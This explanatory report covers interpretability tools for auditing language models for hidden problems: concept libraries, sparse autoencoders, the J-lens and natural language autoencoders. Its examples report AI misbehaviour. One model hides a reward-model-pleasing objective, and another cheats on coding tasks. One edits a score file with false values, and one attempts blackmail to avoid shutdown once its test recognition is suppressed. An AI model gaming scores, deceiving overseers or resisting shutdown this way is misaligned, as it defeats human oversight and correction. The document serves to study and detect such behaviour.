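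Rare concepts are also numerous. In many collections of text, the second most common item is about half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a million concepts followed this pattern exactly, the 33,000 most common would account for 76% of all occurrences. Doubling the library to 66,000 would add less than five percentage points. Working down a frequency list is therefore an inefficient way to reach the rare but serious cases, so auditors should add them by name.

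### Biases in word lists and languages

Lists of common words have gaps that frequency alone doesn't explain. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) built an experimental vocabulary from THINGS, a collection of everyday object concepts, keeping only words that also appear as cues in Small World of Words, a large word-association study. This filter retained 87.1% of natural kinds, such as animals and plants, but only 62.1% of artefacts.

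Multi-word names explain about a quarter of the difference. Word rarity alone doesn't explain the rest, because the gap was just as large among the rarest quarter of concepts. Huynh traces much of it to how the cues were chosen. The list started with words from earlier studies, and words that people often gave as answers were then added. Objects that rarely come to mind when people respond to cues were therefore less likely to enter the list, even if people write about them often.

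Coverage depends on the mix of concepts in the test set. At Huynh's rates, coverage would be 68% for a test set with 100 natural kinds and 300 artefacts, and 81% for one with 300 natural kinds and 100 artefacts. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem and shows where the list needs more names.

Language can introduce similar gaps. Gong and colleagues' dictionary and prompts are both in English, so their result doesn't show how well the list would cover concepts that matter to speakers of other languages. Japanese, for example, distinguishes *honne*, what a person really thinks, from *tatemae*, what they say in public to be polite. A library built in English might have entries for "lying" and "politeness" but none for this distinction, so an audit of a model's honesty in Japanese could mistake ordinary courtesy for deception.

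Speakers of each language need to write their own test concepts, preferably drawn from real conversations. A translated English test set contains only concepts that its English-speaking authors thought of, so it wouldn't reveal the library's gaps in other languages.

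## Finding what the library does not name

When no probe fires, the model may have none of the problems the auditor is worried about, or it may have a problem that the library does not list. The results look the same in both cases. Probes also miss some cases of listed concepts, but an auditor can measure that error by testing the probes on confirmed positives. The auditor can't do this for a concept nobody has thought of, because nobody can build a test set for it.

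A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a serious hidden problem. If the library covers a share c of such problems and its probes catch a share t of the ones it covers, then

chance of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − ct) / (1 − pct)

Suppose the chance of a problem before the audit, p, is 10%, coverage is 60%, and the probes catch 80% of the problems the library covers. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a problem to 5.5%. Perfect probes with the same coverage would lower it to 4.3%, and perfect coverage with the same probes would lower it to 2.2%. With the same probes and coverage of 25.7%, as in Gong and colleagues' test, the chance would be 8.1%.

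### When a listed concept gets the blame

A gap in the library can also produce a wrong finding instead of no finding. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending bottled water. The real cause is that it has learned to please reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The library has an entry for flattery but none for pleasing reward models. The auditor examines 1,000 answers:

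| | Flattering | Not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the reward model | 150 answers, all recommend bottled water | 50 answers, all recommend it |
| Not aimed at the reward model | 80 answers, none recommend it | 720 answers, none recommend it |

The auditor can't see the rows, because no probe separates them. The model recommends bottled water in 150 of the 230 flattering answers (65%) and 50 of the other 770 (6.5%), so flattery seems to make the recommendation ten times as likely. But within each row, flattery makes no difference. If the developers trained the model to stop flattering people, it could keep recommending bottled water as before.

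An intervention can reveal the mistake. If the auditor removes the flattery direction from the activations and the recommendations continue, flattery probably isn't the cause. But the test doesn't identify the actual cause, so the auditor needs a way to search for it without a list of concepts.

### The hidden-objective exercise

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a problem of this kind. They trained a language model on the idea that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

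Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, which is often all an outside auditor can do, and it failed. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show what the autoencoders would have achieved alone.

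### Searching with sparse autoencoders

Peng and colleagues make the general case for using autoencoders to search for unknown concepts. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't specify it in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that surprising headlines get more clicks.

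In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting phrases, and raters found them more helpful.

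The same approach can compare two models. One study found that the larger of two OLMo models was better at using archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would" in historical texts. Another study applied the approach to the human preference data used to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic responses. A fixed library would probably have included toxicity but not archaic spelling.

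Much of the evidence against autoencoders comes from tasks with known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite a test on 113 classification tasks with Google's Gemma-2-9B, in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the activations. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that the test results are unsurprising because an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

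Their argument works well for false discoveries. Once a researcher has used a feature to find a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. An unreliable feature then wastes some time, but the result doesn't depend on it.

It handles missed discoveries less well. A concept without a feature never becomes a hypothesis, so later checks cannot recover it. An autoencoder's features are a second, much longer list that also has gaps, as the London boroughs example shows, and rare but serious concepts are among the most likely to be missing. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case the ability to discover unknown ones would matter less.

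### Reading unspoken words with the J-lens

The J-lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, replaces the library with the model's own vocabulary. For each token in that vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output the token, immediately or later in the text. An auditor can apply it to any activation and read off the highest-scoring tokens.

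The "J" stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at token t and h_final,t′ is the activation in the final layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 short texts, so it reflects what an activation usually leads to, not what it happens to do in one context. The readout is

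lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a toy model computes two numbers, and W contains the vectors (2, 0) for "fake" and (0, 1) for "code". Applied directly to a middle-layer activation of (1, 2), W gives both words a score of 2. If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J turns the activation into (2, 1), and the scores become 4 for "fake" and 1 for "code". Older methods that skip this correction give mostly unreadable results in earlier layers. J only has to be computed once per model, and in the researchers' tests, computing it from just 10 texts was enough to beat the older methods.

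*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the J-lens on the model from the hidden-objective exercise, using ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe. At the start of the response, the top 25 words in the middle layers included "reward" and "bias", along with unremarkable words such as "assistant" and "chat". Neither "reward" nor "bias" appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. This would have been a useful clue for the team that could only send prompts, but the J-lens requires access to the model's activations.

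Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and this had led to broader misbehaviour. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts. On a request for a function that checks credit card numbers, they started the response with the word "I" and read the lens there. A clean model's top words were "code", "request" and "prompt", but this model's included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". These words had already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before the model had practised it. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. The lens showed no sign of the problem on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed it.

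In both cases the researchers knew what was wrong and counted words they had chosen to match it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among 25 words, at many tokens and layers. Deliberately training a model to misbehave may also make the relevant concepts more prominent than they would be in a model that developed the problem by accident.

Some evidence comes from ordinary models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model had to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values.

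The J-lens also revealed an unlisted cause of good behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). It also wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

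An auditor using a library with entries for honesty and kindness, but none for recognising a test, could have credited all the good behaviour to the model's values. Those values did explain most of it, since the model still declined in 93% of the runs with test recognition removed. The removal may have worked partly by keeping the model from writing that it was in a test, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of unspoken recognition from the effect of writing it down.

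The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can't name a word that the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. In the emails about the affair, "blackmail" appeared only as "black" for this reason. The template lens can name "blackmail", but only if somebody has put the word on its list. The J-lens also doesn't show how words relate to each other. A readout of "user", "lie" and "discover" fits both a user who has discovered a lie and a plan to lie to the user.

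### Describing activations in phrases and sentences

The oracle lens, from the same researchers, produces short phrases without a list. It needs two extra language models. The researchers first train a reconstructor to turn a phrase into the concept vector that the template lens would compute for it. They then freeze the reconstructor and train an oracle to generate phrases from an activation, rewarding it when a weighted sum of the reconstructor's vectors for those phrases comes close to the original activation.

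At an ordinary word in the blackmail emails, the oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On a piece of faulty code, they included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. For most tokens, though, the phrases only predicted the upcoming text. Comments on the situation appeared mainly at punctuation and line breaks, so an auditor with a limited budget should probably look there first.

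After whitening, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations on average. The researchers' own oracle for Claude Haiku 4.5 is not public, but Gong and colleagues used a public version for Qwen3.6-27B. That version reads a single layer, so it can't find a concept that appears only in earlier layers.

Natural language autoencoders go further and produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation h in a text z, and another to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both try to minimise

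‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The two models start as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that point, the rebuilt activations capture 30–40% of the variation. After full training, they capture 60–80%.

The method has found a cause that a library would almost certainly have missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When one user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, the descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

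Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to automated agents investigating the model with the hidden objective. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. They still needed the model's activations, so the method doesn't help an auditor who can only send prompts.

The main risk is invented details, as Anthropic's April system card warned. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. This can happen because the training objective rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not every statement in it is true, and naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may help more than naming none. The general theme is usually right, and recurring claims are more reliable than isolated ones.

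The oracle lens may invent less than a natural language autoencoder, because its reconstructor is fixed before the oracle starts to learn. The autoencoder's describer and reconstructor train together, so the reconstructor can adapt to whatever the describer tends to write. This expectation is reasonable, but *Verbalizable Representations* offers it only as a suspicion, without a measured comparison.

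The same researchers did compare the other tools. An automated investigator judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder. With the J-lens, it did much worse on one about cheating (4.5 against 10.0 out of 10) and on the one about the Russian answer (6.0 against 9.9). There, the J-lens showed no Russian-related words before "vodka". The comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from earlier work on natural language autoencoders, but the champagne test suggests that the J-lens did miss something in the Russian case.

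### What words leave out

All these methods describe activations in words, but a model can use information that its words don't reveal. *Verbalizable Representations* tested this with four properties of text: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For each property, the researchers made a probe from the difference in mean activations and removed the part of the probe that the J-lens could read.

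Sentences in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Conversely, when the researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose in the ranking while the Python probe hardly moved. The probe hardly moved partly because the researchers had removed the directions the J-lens reads from it. The probe's design doesn't explain the low rank of "past", which comes from the lens's ordinary readout.

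The researchers found a similar gap in a task where the model continued a text with fixed-width lines. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed its answer, but the same swap did not affect where it broke lines. A model might likewise carry out a well-practised bad habit without any words in the readout that reveal it.

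To estimate how much lies outside the J-lens's reach, the researchers applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders. They measured whether a feature pointed clearly to a few words or weakly to many, using the excess kurtosis of its scores s over the vocabulary:

κ = average of (s − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A bell curve gives κ = 0, and a few very high scores among many ordinary ones give a large value. A feature for numerical limits had κ = 20.9, with several forms of the word "limit" among the highest scores. The researchers excluded features that mainly cause the model to output a particular word next. At most about 15% of all the features passed the test in any layer.

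People can name more than 15% of the features. Those that failed included one for the loop variable in code that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Both are easy to describe, but not in a single word that the model would use. A library can include such concepts, and a probe can detect them, but somebody has to find them by a method other than the J-lens.

Running two different searches gives a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose an autoencoder finds 20 unlisted problems and the J-lens finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The J-lens found half of the autoencoder's 20, so if the searches are independent, its 15 are about half of all the problems. That puts the total at about 30. The two searches together found 25, so they missed about 5. If both searches tend to miss the same things, such as habits that don't show up in words, the true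 total is higher.

### How naming distorts a discovery

Language models now name most autoencoder features and clusters of activations. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) asked ChatGPT to name groups of words with similar activations in BERT, an early language model. Human raters found 90.7% of the names acceptable but judged a quarter of those imprecise. The raters often disagreed about precision (kappa of only about 0.3).

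ChatGPT strongly preferred names based on meaning. For example, it gave the name "Actions/Events in News Articles" to a group of verbs in the third person singular, such as "says" or "runs". Human annotators attributed 16.7% of the groups to a property of the words themselves, such as being abbreviations, while ChatGPT did so for 1.1%. An auditor who read only ChatGPT's names would conclude that the model organised its words almost entirely by topic.

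ChatGPT also gave no name to 10 groups, including one about crime and assault, because the requests triggered its content filter. Features about violence, abuse or illegal acts are often the ones a safety auditor most wants to find, so the auditor should count the features that a naming model refuses to describe and have people read them.

Mousi and colleagues also count it as a success that ChatGPT named 21 of 26 groups that people had found uninterpretable. Some of those names may well be right, but a language model can produce a plausible name for almost any list of words, so getting a name is not evidence that the group has a common theme.

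Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the wording of the request still matters. Mousi and colleagues asked for a short label that best described a list of words, which encourages the model to name a topic. Adding sentences that contained the words improved 11 of 40 poor names. For example, "Numerical Data" became "Cricket Scores". An auditor can also ask separately about meaning, grammar, format and position in the text, and keep more than one name until a test shows which fits best.

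### Testing a name

In the usual test, as Peng and colleagues describe it, a language model labels new texts using only the proposed name, and the auditor compares those labels with the texts on which the feature fires. The result depends heavily on which texts the auditor chooses. Suppose a feature fires on praise for the user's own work, and the auditor tests two names for it on 50 texts where it fires and 50 where it doesn't.

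| Name | Fits texts that activate the feature | Fits random other texts | Fits near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Praise" | 48 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| "Praise for the user's own work" | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

When the comparison texts are random, the name "praise" sorts 97% of the 100 texts correctly and the more accurate name sorts 96%. When they are near misses, such as praise for a film or for the user's home town, the scores are 68% and 93%, and only this comparison shows that "praise" is too broad.

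A high probe score is weak evidence that a group's name is right. Mousi and colleagues trained linear probes on some of their named groups, and the probes they list were 94% to 100% accurate. But the groups came from clustering the same activations, so we would expect a probe to separate them. For "Names of people and places in the Middle East", accuracy was 97% but selectivity was only 6 points, which suggests that the probe mostly memorised the words.

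*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) warns that a convincing name with weak evidence can mislead the users of an audit. Its method adds small modules to a text classifier, and these modules learn concepts without human labels. A language model proposes names for the concepts from typical phrases and examples, and a referee step checks whether that evidence supports the names. The researchers then switch off the concepts that contributed most to a prediction and compare the effect with that of switching off the same number at random.

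That comparison tests whether the classifier uses a concept, but not whether the concept is named correctly. A toxicity classifier could rely heavily on a concept named "anger" that actually detects swear words. To test the name, the auditor can write angry texts without swear words and cheerful texts with them, and see which activate the concept.

### From a discovery to a library entry

A rough entry is quick to make. To detect when a model recognises a test, *Verbalizable Representations* took the average J-lens score of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. A natural language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in test transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, and the score separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 test suites to look more like real use, the average score fell on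 all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on 8.

This is good evidence that the score measures something related to recognising a test, but the score isn't ready to use as an alarm. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% would catch about 40 of the 198 flagged points and also raise alarms on about 940 unflagged ones. The two words can also score highly in an ordinary conversation about novels or computer simulations.

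A full entry takes more work. Suppose the auditor sees "reward" and "bias" in a new model's readouts and suspects that the model is trying to get high scores from its reward model.

1. Save the evidence before naming it, including the inputs, the layer, the tokens and the full readout. Otherwise the first name may decide what everybody sees later.
2. Repeat the observation on new inputs, since a search through many features will turn up some differences by chance.
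3. Write several competing explanations. The model might be trying to please a reward model, reading about machine learning, or discussing bias in the ordinary sense.
4. Test each explanation on texts for which they make different predictions. A banana bread recipe is useful here, since it has nothing to do with machine learning or social bias.
5. Check whether an existing probe already detects the concept. If the flattery probe fires on the same answers, compare flattering and plain answers with and without the suspected cause.
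6. Write a definition, link the entry to any broader concept, and decide whether it needs subtypes, such as changing an answer to raise its score and concealing that the score was the reason.
7. Build new positive and negative examples, including near misses. Texts that led to the discovery can go into the training set but not the test set, because the auditor chose them for their high scores.
8. Train a probe, have people check the test labels, and set the threshold on ordinary conversations.
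9. Remove the concept's direction from the activations and see whether the suspicious behaviour changes more than it does after removing random directions.
10. Run the finished entry on earlier models as well. If it fires on them too, the problem is older than its discovery, and the reports on those models need correcting.
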